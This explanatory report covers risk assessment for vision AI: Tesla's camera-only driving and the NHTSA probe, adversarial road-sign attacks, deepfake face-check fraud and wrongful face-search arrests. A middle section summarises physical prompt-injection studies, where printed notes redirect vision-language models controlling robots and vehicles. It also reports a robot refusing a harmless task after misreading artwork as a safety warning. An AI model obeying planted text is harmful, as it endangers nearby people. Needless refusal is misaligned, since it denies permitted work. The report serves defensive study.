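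Poor visibility generally has little effect on radar, and glare has little effect on lidar, but dense fog scatters lidar's laser light, so Jalopnik's claim that poor visibility barely affects either sensor is too broad. A second sensor is useful because it fails at different times from the camera. If a camera misses a stopped car in fog 30% of the time and a radar misses it 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, both miss it only 3% of the time. A second sensor can also help the system recognise that its cameras are impaired. For example, the radar might detect a vehicle 80 metres ahead while the camera shows an empty road. A car with only cameras has to assess the quality of its images from the images themselves.

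The cost is more false alarms, because a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will brake for the mistakes of both.

Tesla's main response to glare is a "direct photon-counting" capability. According to NHTSA's summary of the first stage of its investigation, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that this capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail that processing would wash out. It would presumably help less with thick fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In its July request, NHTSA asked Tesla to say, for each crash, whether the capability would have improved detection.

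Tests of other companies' cars show that the number of sensors alone does not determine how well a system detects people. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, tested automatic braking for pedestrians at night on three 2023 models. A dummy crossed the road in dark clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips like those worn by road workers. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 each hit it in more than 80% of their runs, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. Reflective clothing makes a person easier for a human driver to see, but it often made the Honda and the Mazda do worse, possibly because bright strips on a dark body break up the outline the software has learned to recognise as a person.

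The Subaru detects pedestrians with a pair of cameras, while the other two cars combine a camera with radar. Three cars are too few to show that cameras alone work better, but the result does show that adding radar doesn't guarantee detection when the software needs the camera to confirm that something is a pedestrian. Because the test used a simple crossing, it can't be used to estimate injury rates on real roads. It did identify a risk to people an assessor might overlook, such as road workers and emergency crews, who wear reflective strips because their work puts them in front of cars in the dark.

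In the other case, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph. By the formula above, an attentive driver would have needed 2.9 seconds.

But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and discarded her previous positions each time, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The system had plenty of time to react, so poor visibility was not the problem.

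### Since July 2026

NHTSA wants the emails, tests and reports behind a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla handed over earlier in the investigation, because the document appears relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets the request as directing the investigation toward the decision to remove radar. The document is not public, and Playtech rightly warns that its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case.

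Tesla's 24 answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash, and the updates that reduced false braking. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a finding or a recall.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to a first group of owners in November 2026. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla says the new version improves the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25 and controls speed better in bad weather. UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* notes that Tesla did not publish the absolute figures behind the claim.

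The company's claim of a 25-fold improvement could be true even if the system handles fog and glare no better than before. Such an improvement leaves 4% of the critical cases, which could include every case caused by poor visibility if those made up less than 4% of the original total. The measure may also miss the most dangerous cases. If it counts the times a driver stepped in, it leaves out drivers who did not notice that they needed to, as seems to have happened in some of the nine crashes.

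Tesla's release notes also say that version 15 makes driver monitoring less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles. Drivers need the most warning in these profiles. Suppose drivers used to miss 2% of the cases in which they had to step in, and miss 10% with less monitoring. Cutting those cases by a factor of 25 would then cut the number that drivers miss by only a factor of five.

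## Judging the risk of deliberate attack

Someone could also mislead a car's cameras on purpose, and keep doing it for as long as it worked. An assessor has to decide how much weight to give this risk, often for a system that nobody is known to have attacked.

### Why the average error rate does not help

A vision model works largely by multiplying the numbers in an image by its weights and adding up the results. A small colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose the model's score were a single sum in which every weight had the same size, some positive and some negative. If a faulty sensor changes each number up or down at random by the same tiny amount, the effects mostly cancel, and the score moves by roughly √150,000, or 390, times the effect of one change. If an attacker chooses the direction of every change so that all of them push the score the same way, it moves by 150,000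 times the effect of one change.

The two pictures look equally speckled to a person, but the chosen pattern changes the score nearly 400 times as much. Real models are more complicated than one sum, but they respond to small changes similarly enough that faint patterns can mislead them. A sticker on a real object instead makes large changes to a small part of the picture, and it has to keep working as the distance, angle and light vary.

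An ordinary accuracy test measures only errors that nobody chose. If p is the share of inputs that an attacker controls, e the ordinary error rate and s the attacker's success rate, then

total error rate = (1 − p) × e + p × s

Suppose a system misreads one ordinary image in 100,000, and an attacker who always succeeds supplies one image in 10,000. The attacker then causes ten times as many errors as ordinary images do, and no test on ordinary images, however large, would have predicted this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends analysing a model from an attacker's point of view to estimate its worst case. This analysis estimates how often attacks would succeed, but not how often they would occur.

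### Altered road signs, in the laboratory and on real cars

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that stickers on a stop sign could make research models misread it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed limit signs.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well such attacks work on cars sold to the public. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the software, including the 2018 one, and made two versions of each. They then drove four cars from 2023 and 2024 past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs, three times for each combination.

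Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested their attacks on unfamiliar research models. The other two combinations worked every time, and both kept the same car from detecting the stop sign. One of them used the 2018 attack, which had the lowest published rate of the three (18.9%). The attack with the highest published rate (89.8%) failed on all four cars, so the laboratory figures did not rank the attacks correctly.

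Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Those three still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work throughout the approach, while one that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

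Suppose the car gets ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance would hide it throughout the approach only 35% of the time. A false sign that fools the car 10% of the time at each chance would fool it at least once 65% of the time. Neighbouring moments look alike, so the real figures would be closer to 90% and 10%, but averaging over moments still overstates the danger of hiding attacks and understates the danger of false signs. When Wang and colleagues took the stored signs into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to at most 6.6%, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

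Storage can't be the whole explanation. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six altered stop signs, and the car that two of them fooled did store signs. The tests also took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed but less than four seconds at 30 mph, so on a real road it would have fewer chances to recognise an altered sign.

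Even when stickers cause a vision system to misread a stop sign, a driver can still recognize it. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could remove the sign, which would mislead human drivers too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

### Written instructions that a model reads

Vision-language models can read, which gives attackers a simpler method than stickers. A model may treat words on a sign or a sheet of paper as an instruction from its user, a weakness security researchers call prompt injection. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs to attack models that landed drones, drove cars and tracked objects from the air, as well as a real robotic vehicle.

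In Ling, Hu and colleagues' *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026), the attacker could place printed words in a scene but could not see the user's request or query the system. The attacks succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulations with ten models, and more than 80% of the time on a real ground vehicle.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues found much lower rates. They photographed a table with baskets, plastic fruit and a printed note, and asked three models to plan a robot's next action. Over 5,670 trials, the notes misled GPT-4o 27.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0%.

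The difference comes partly from what the researchers averaged. Samarakoon and colleagues tried a fixed list of 20 notes and averaged over all of them, including the weak ones. Ling and colleagues selected words and positions that were likely to work, as an attacker would. A low average over many attempts is therefore not very reassuring when the attacker needs only the best one.

Neither experiment shows harm to anyone. In the fruit-sorting study, the models only returned written plans and no robot moved. All three models are now old. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note, so an operator who logged and screened that reasoning could catch many such attacks before a robot moved.

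Covering all text in the picture stopped every attack in that study, but it would also keep a robot from obeying a genuine written warning. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm that ran on GPT-4o and had to put a toy in a box. Without protection, it ignored a handwritten note that the paint was still wet. When the only text nearby was part of an artwork, it treated the words as a safety alert and refused a harmless task. The problem is harder for an app that describes packets and letters to blind people, because its main purpose is to read text.

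### Fraud against face checks

Criminals have made money by deceiving systems that check a customer's identity from a video of their face. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) reviews eight widely cited attacks on machine learning, only one of which involved a large theft. In that attack, fraudsters in China stole people's photographs, animated them to pass a government tax office's face check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices.

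The method has since become easier. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) analysed 17 face-swapping tools and found that many were imperfect, but some could impersonate a person convincingly in real time. The newsletter This Week in Fintech (2026) describes a man who, according to Spanish police, posed as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates. His own face briefly showed through the false one.

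These videos are adversarial inputs, but they don't rely on invisible patterns. They would probably fool many human clerks as well.

The frequency of such fraud is harder to establish. Digital Watch's *Deepfake and AI fraud surges despite stable identity-fraud rates* (2025) reports figures from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. The overall rate of identity fraud fell from 2.6% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, while elaborate schemes that combine methods became more common. Sumsub has a commercial reason to stress the threat, though it also has the data. Criminals can avoid having to fool the check by pressuring victims into passing it with their own faces and documents. Biometric Update's *Protect every layer of identity to thwart deepfake injection attacks* reports that Entrust, another vendor, sees this as a growing threat.

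The bank or tax office loses money, but the person whose face the criminal used may find a loan or an account in their name. That person may never have dealt with the bank and has no way to see the face check that failed.

Stricter checks also harm honest customers. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that protective measures can create friction for users, but fraud statistics don't show how many people give up or lose access. Suppose a million people each apply for an account, and 2.2% of the applications are fraudulent. If a stricter check stops 95% of the fraud instead of 90%, but wrongly refuses 3% of honest applicants instead of 1%, it stops 1,100 more fraudulent applications and refuses 19,560 more honest people.

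| Outcome | Old check | Stricter check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications stopped | 19,800 | 20,900 | 1,100 more |
| Honest people refused | 9,780 | 29,340 | 19,560 more |

The stricter check refuses about 18 more honest people for each extra fraud it stops. That may be acceptable if a refused customer can visit a branch the next day, but it is much worse if the check controls access to a pension and the nearest office is hours away. The refusals may also affect some groups more than others. When the National Physical Laboratory raised the threshold on the police face search, the share of true matches the algorithm found fell furthest for Black volunteers. A bank should find out whether its own check has the same fault.

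### Do attackers bother?

Many security practitioners think researchers worry too much about images computed to fool vision systems. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make this case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. (A gradient shows which way to change each number in an image.) They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

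The researchers then examined a commercial system that uses image classifiers to detect phishing pages, fake websites that imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to evade detection. These used simple tricks such as blurred, cropped or missing logos, and none appeared to require computing a gradient.

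Attackers tend to favour simple techniques because fooling a model may not get them past the rest of the system, and it takes expensive skilled work. Facebook's spam defences, for instance, check for automated activity, fake accounts and odd behaviour before a model judges the picture. In a contest to get phishing pages past detectors, the winning team of two took 42 days, although it sent the detectors only 320 queries. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) advises testers to start with simple techniques aimed at the whole system, because real adversaries are more likely to try those. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes a "striking absence" of documented harm from gradient-based attacks after a decade of research, though it adds that the risk may change as vision models gain control over physical systems.

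The opposing view is that few incidents are on record because few people could recognise one, and that the rewards for attackers are growing. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images so that people would see nothing wrong but commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, would misread them. They used methods known for over a decade, and their success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or miss explicit content. Fooling such models earned little when they only sorted photographs. Now people ask them whether a news picture is genuine or which watch to buy, so an attacker who controls the picture can profit from the answer.

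The phishing evidence has a gap that favours this view, because Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages that had received an uncertain score. An attack that works well produces a confident wrong answer, so they would have missed it. They concede that they cannot be certain how any page was made, and their conference slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on whether real attackers compute gradients. *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, which assembled a database of 32 AI security incidents, also found that published reports leave out crucial details about the company and the system.

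Still, weak reporting doesn't by itself show that hidden attacks exist. Actively searching the places where they would be found would help settle the dispute. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes such a search for a related threat, models secretly tampered with during training. The search found no coordinated attacks among models in public repositories.

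To find adversarial inputs, investigators could take a random sample of images that a system had accepted with high confidence and look for signs of manipulation. They would first have to plant known attacks in the sample to learn what share, c, they catch. If they find no real attacks in n images, the upper limit on the true rate is 3 / (n × c), compared with 3/n for the re-read X-rays. If they catch one planted attack in five, finding no real attacks in 10,000 images would still be consistent with about one attack in every 670 images.

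Confirmed losses are a second source of evidence. A bank could keep the video from every account that later proved fraudulent and have specialists work out how the criminal passed the check. If computed patterns stay rare in those files year after year, the practitioners are right about banks, but if they make up a growing share as the tools get cheaper, Zhang and colleagues are right about incentives.

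The evidence so far favours the practitioners on computed patterns, which have been demonstrated many times but have almost no known victims. That is no reason to ignore deliberate deception in general, because criminals have harmed people by using their faces without computing any such pattern.

### When the weakness protects people

An attack on a computer vision system can also protect people. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that a face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. A photographer might alter pictures of a demonstration so that the police can't use software to identify the people in them. A company that hardens its software against such alterations makes it more reliable, but may also help a government find its critics.

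Albert and colleagues describe how surveillance of protesters could escalate. Protesters wear masks, so the state buys software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters turn to specially patterned clothing and glasses, and the state eventually identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Each step by the state fixes a robustness failure, and the people under surveillance end up with less privacy than they started with. Albert and colleagues want companies to refuse to harden systems for customers who would use them against peaceful protesters, but they acknowledge that voluntary rules have limits, as experience with commercial spyware has shown.

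The argument is strongest where people can't opt out of a system and evading it hurts no third party. It does not apply to a bank's face check, where a successful deception harms a stranger. Police face searches fall between these cases, since the same weakness could help both a demonstrator and a violent offender avoid identification.

People who rely on such protection also need to know whether it works. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven papers on hats, clothing, patches and glasses meant to defeat person detection or face recognition. One paper did not report how many people had worn the item. The other six had 25 participants in total, and two of those six had only one participant each. Only one of the seven papers reported its participants' race, and none discussed consent procedures. Some of the participants were the researchers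 themselves or their friends.

If a hat works for the one person who tries it, the true success rate could still be as low as 5%. If it works for ten out of ten, the rate could be as low as 74% among people like those ten. Skin tone, build and how someone wears a shirt could all affect the result. Advocates had already approached several of the reviewers about using these techniques in dangerous situations, where a failure could lead to an arrest. The item may also attract attention, and Raff and colleagues note that a conspicuous sticker on a hat shows anyone watching that the wearer is trying to hide.

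### Questions for a particular system

An assessor can judge the risk of most attacks by asking who would gain, what access they would need, whether they could get the same result more easily another way, who would be hurt and whether anyone would notice. The answers differ sharply between a vision system used by a bank and one used in a car.

| Question | Face check for opening a bank account | Road sign recognition in a car |
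|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | A thief, who gets an account or a loan | Hardly anyone, financially |
| What access do they need? | A victim's photograph and face-swapping software | A public road, and a design that works on that car |
| What could they do more cheaply? | Pressure the victim into passing the check | Remove or cover the sign |
| Who gets hurt? | The person impersonated, and the bank | People in the car and at the junction |
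| Would anyone notice? | The victim, perhaps months later | The driver, if watching the road |

Easier ways to achieve an attacker's goal deserve as much attention as the attack itself. Raff and colleagues give the example of a criminal who wants to change a patient's diagnosis. Altering a scan so that software misreads it takes far more effort than altering the medical record, so a hospital that secured its scan reader but not its records would not protect patients from this criminal. Similarly, better detection of face-swapped video does not help a customer who is being threatened off camera.

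The assessor should ask these questions of people who know how the fraud works, such as the bank's investigators, as well as the engineers who built the model. All the answers can change when the model has a new use. For example, a printed note that misleads a model into writing a bad plan does little harm until somebody connects the model to a robot arm, which could injure a worker beside it.

Nobody can look up how often attacks will come, but an assessor can work out how often they would have to come to justify a defence. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a hardened one that is less accurate by z. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the hardened one does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If an error caused by an attack is r times as bad as an ordinary error, the two models do equally well when the share of inputs that are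 attacks is

p = z / (z + r × (A − z))

If hardening a model lowers its accuracy from 95% to 94%, and all errors are equally harmful, the hardened model is worth using only if more than one input in 95 is an attack. If an error caused by an attack does 100 times as much harm as any other error, the threshold falls to one in 9,400. At Sumsub's fraud rate of 2.2%, a bank would reach that threshold if about one in every 200 fraudulent attempts were such an attack, which is quite plausible. Attacks on cars' sign recognition have no known victims, so even one attack in 9,400 signs would be far too high an estimate.

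Hardening the model also transfers harm, which the break-even point does not show. Over a million checks, the hardened model would stop about 100 attacks and make about 10,000 more ordinary mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on r, and the 10,000 people affected by those mistakes will probably choose a lower value than the bank does.

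## Counting the harm and comparing it with the alternative

To decide whether a system does more harm than good, an assessor needs to know how many people it has harmed, how often people have used it, and how many people would have been harmed without it (the baseline).

excess harm per use = people harmed ÷ uses − baseline harm per use

Unreported harm can make a system look safer than the method it replaced when it is actually more harmful. Suppose a system is known to have harmed 20 people in a million uses, and the old method harmed 30 in a million. If half of the system's victims were never reported, it harmed 40, ten more than the old method.

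### Why the totals for wrongful arrests differ

During 2026, different bodies put the number of Americans wrongly arrested after a face search at at least nine, at least 15 and at least 16. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives the figure of nine, for March. It probably adds Angela Lipps, the woman jailed over the Fargo bank thefts, to eight cases that the Washington Post had documented in January 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* cites the Post's eight and calls her at least the ninth. If the figure was reached this way, it was already out of date, because Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* had counted ten by August 2025.

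The most useful count is Yu and Wessler's list for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), published in April 2026, which gives the name of the person arrested, the place and the date for each of 14 arrests. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that the ACLU's count was at least 15 by June. The addition is presumably Jalil Richardson, whose case became public after April. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (2026) attributes the count of 16 to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project but gives no list, so readers can't check who the sixteenth person is.

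At least five cases are missing from the April list.

| Case | Why a list might omit it |
|---|---|
| Jalil Richardson, jailed for 86 days over a stolen car | It became public after April |
| A Nebraska man held on a Kentucky detective's match | It may have become public after April |
| Francisco Arteaga, held for four years in New Jersey | Unclear |
| A man held for a month in New York in 2022 | His case is known from public defenders, and the police dispute that they have made any false arrests this way |
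| A supermarket assistant manager in Jacksonville, Florida | The software found the right face |

The Nebraska and New Jersey cases come from the AI Incident Database's *wrongfully arrested individuals* entry and a related entry. Adding all five to the April list gives 19.

The Jacksonville case shows how much depends on the definition. According to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, a sex offender took two photographs from the man's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer. Police searched with those photographs, and the program correctly returned the man they showed. An engineer counting the software's errors would leave him out. Someone counting the people harmed by how police use face searches has to include him, since he went to jail and then had to live apart from his children. (The same may be true of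 Lipps.)

A count also lags behind events. An ACLU submission from April 2024, which Tom's Hardware cites, covered seven cases. The 2026 list shows that police had arrested nine of the 14 people on it by then, so at least two were missing from the submission. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but the ACLU didn't publicise her case until almost five years later. The current total is probably missing some arrests from 2024 and 2025 for the same reason.

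Other cases may never surface, because many defendants do not know that police ran a face search. Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests, but fewer than 7% of defendants learned of the search, according to the AI Incident Database. If only 7% of wrongful arrests nationwide came to light, the 16 known cases would imply about 230. This is only an illustration, because lawyers can uncover searches that police never disclosed, and Miami may be unusual. But it shows that the difference between nine and 16 is small compared with the uncertainty about how many cases are unreported.

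Turning the total of 16 into a rate also requires the number of arrests made with the help of face searches. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York's police made 2,878 such arrests in the first five years they used the technology, but there is no national figure.

### What incident databases over-represent

Databases of AI incidents cover many more kinds of harm, but they have the same weakness. Jiao and colleagues, who classified 1,331 incidents involving children, warn that reporting favours "acute, legally actionable, and media-legible events" over harms that build up slowly or in private. Their sources are mostly in English, and none contains a child's own account, because a journalist, litigant, regulator or company told each story.

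Police pointing guns at a boy with a bag of crisps is the kind of event that gets reported, but a blind person's wrong dose of medicine will probably never appear in a database.

The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of people harmed. *Incident 896* in the AI Incident Database is a single entry that covers at least eight people whom police wrongly arrested. One event can also produce several entries when different databases record it separately. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates, but 86% of their incidents came from one source, the OECD's monitor, so the mix of harms they found depends heavily on what that monitor picks up. In 112 of the 1,331 incidents, they could not assign any harm to an individual because the reports lacked detail.

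General robustness or reliability failures are the main cause of only 128 of the incidents, about one in ten. This doesn't establish their share of all harms to children, because a third of the collection concerns sexualised or exploitative images, which lead to police investigations and news stories, while unnoticed errors lead to neither.

American crash reports are more complete in one respect, because NHTSA requires companies to file them. But a company can ask the regulator to withhold the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. Tesla has routinely had its crash descriptions redacted, so outsiders often can't tell whether the car failed to detect an obstacle or the driver overrode it. The reports also omit mileage. Tesla accounts for most of the crashes reported with Level 2 systems, but Teslarati's *Tesla plans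 big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) points out that this is partly because its cars drive far more miles with such systems engaged.

### No reported arrests in half a million searches

British forces ran more than half a million face searches of the Police National Database between 2018 and 2024. By November 2025, they had reported no wrongful arrests from such searches, according to police chiefs' documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. This is encouraging, and a simple calculation can show how much reassurance it gives.

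If each search has a chance p of leading to a wrongful arrest, the chance of getting through n searches without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

The same limit, which statisticians call the rule of three, applied to the re-read X-rays. With n = 500,000, it gives a rate of at most 6 per million. At the current rate of about 300,000 searches a year, that would mean fewer than two wrongful arrests annually.

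The rule assumes that the searches are alike, which is roughly true here. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, reports that forces ran nearly 20,000 searches in 2021, before an upgraded algorithm came into wide use, and 85,000 in 2022. At least 420,000 of the half million must therefore have used the newer algorithm, and applying the rule to those alone gives a limit of about 7 per million.

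The rule also assumes that every wrongful arrest would have been reported. If only a share c would have been, the limit becomes 3 / (n × c), as in the search for undetected attacks.

| Share that would have been reported | Upper limit per million searches | Wrongful arrests a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 2 |
| Half | 12 | 4 |
| One in 10 | 60 | 18 |
| One in 50 | 300 | 90 |

If no wrongful arrest would ever have been reported, the half million searches provide no information at all.

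The evidence suggests that c is well below 1. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 over a burglary 100 miles away. He did not learn that a face search had picked him until he complained. Wilding and Booth report that an officer told Choudhury he saw no need to raise the case "as part of wider organisational learning". Two solicitors told Wilding that they were working on other claims of wrongful arrest after face matches. Police forces also neglect their own audits, and over half of the forces in England and Wales sent in incomplete figures or none.

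The zero may even have been wrong when police recorded it. South Wales Police paid damages to a man they had held for 13 hours after he came 32nd in a list of suggested matches for a stalking suspect. Wilding dates the payment to November and the earlier article to January, but legal claims take time, so the arrest almost certainly came before the police chiefs' count. Neither article names the database. Computer Weekly quotes a police representative as saying that "use of this has never resulted in a wrongful arrest in South Wales". The statement may refer only to live cameras, but if it covers all face recognition, the payment contradicts it.

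Choudhury's case brought the reported total to at least one but barely changed the upper limit. With one event instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. By early 2026 the forces had run roughly 800,000 searches since 2018, and 4.7 divided by 800,000 is again about 6 per million. A single reported case is weak evidence about the rate, but it proves that the procedure can fail, a possibility that no number of searches without a reported case could have ruled out.

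For somebody who has been arrested, the rate of wrongful arrests per arrest matters more than the rate per search. If British searches led to arrests as often as Miami's did, about 7% of the time, the half million searches would have produced some 37,000 arrests, and the limit would be about 80 wrongful arrests per million arrests, or 13 times the figure per search. The choice of denominator matters for live cameras too. In Western Australia, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* (2026), eight wrong alerts were 0.0009% of the faces that police scanned but 3.8% of all the alerts.

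### Tesla's baselines

Tesla publishes how far its cars travel between major collisions, which it defines as those that set off an airbag. The recent North American figures are from Teslarati, and the last column adds the rate per 100 million miles.

| Cars | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged | 5.1 to 5.7 million | 18 to 20 |
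| Teslas driven manually, with emergency braking and similar features | 2.1 million | 48 |
| American average, as Tesla estimates it | 699,000 | 143 |

Tesla usually compares the first row with the third, which makes FSD look more than seven times as safe. But by these figures, a Tesla driven by a person is already three times as safe as the average, for reasons unrelated to FSD. The cars are newer, they brake automatically, and their owners may be a different group of drivers. Independent researchers consider it fairer to compare FSD with Teslas driven by people, which makes FSD look about 2.4 to 2.7 times as safe.

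The smaller factor isn't a reliable estimate either, because drivers choose when to engage the system. Suppose that manual driving and FSD both lead to one major collision per million miles in cities and 0.25 on motorways. If 80% of manual miles are in cities, the manual rate is 0.85 per million miles. If 80% of FSD miles are on motorways, the FSD rate is 0.40. FSD then looks about twice as safe, only because more of its miles are on motorways.

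Where cars are driven can distort comparisons of their crash rates. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data* (2023), the transport researcher Noah Goodall examined Tesla's Autopilot. Cars using it seemed to crash 43% less than cars with simpler driver assistance, but the advantage fell to 10% once he allowed for their larger share of motorway driving. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on motorways, so the correction for Tesla's later Full Self-Driving (FSD) system is probably smaller.

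Crashes soon after a driver takes over from FSD are also difficult to classify. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was engaged within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility uses 15 seconds. If a driver sees trouble, takes over and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's method adds the crash to the manual total. This makes FSD look safer and manual driving look more dangerous. Some of those crashes, though, would have happened to any driver on that road.

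Tesla reports even better figures for Europe, where cars using FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions than its manually driven cars over more than 100 million kilometres. At the American rate, FSD would have had only about 12 major collisions over that distance, so the ratio could change a lot by chance.

### Comparisons with a better baseline

Counting is easier for Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers, because no human can take over the wheel before a crash. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues, who work for or with the company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers. They took the human figures from the same cities and kinds of street, and adjusted them for minor injuries that people never report to the police. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (plausible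 range 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

This is much stronger evidence than a national average, even though it comes from the company itself. It applies to cars that carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so it can't be used to defend a system that uses only cameras. The 11 crash types describe what the car hit and how, so they don't show how the cars perform in fog.

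Deaths are too rare to compare over such a distance. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance again comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the human death rate. If one mile in a hundred is foggy, showing the same for fog alone would take a hundred times the total distance, or less if human drivers have a higher death rate in fog.

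A randomised trial provides its own baseline. The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, an AI system scored each examination, and one radiologist read the low-risk ones while two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. Because the women were assigned at random, any differences in age or health between the groups arose by chance.

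| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers that surfaced before the next screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. The third row, from the final results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, bears most directly on missed disease. Finding more cancers at screening helps only if some of them would otherwise have grown, and a fall in the cancers that surface later is a sign of that. These later cancers fell by 12%, but the plausible range ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not much worse than two radiologists, and it did.

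The trial used one AI product and one type of mammography machine. Its result may not hold at clinics with other equipment, because in the Swiss study a different product did much worse on Philips machines.

### Whether a net benefit excuses a known failure

If the fairer Tesla comparison is right, FSD cuts major collisions by a factor of 2.4, and people are safer on average with it than without it. Its trouble with fog and glare could still matter, because the average could conceal a poor record in those conditions. The next table illustrates this for fog. Its totals match the rates above, but the split between clear air and fog is invented. Each column covers a billion miles, of which 10 million are in fog.

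| Major collisions | Manual driving | FSD | FSD with fog fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In clear air | 465 | 158 | 158 |
| In fog | 15 | 42 | 15 |
| Total | 480 | 200 | 173 |

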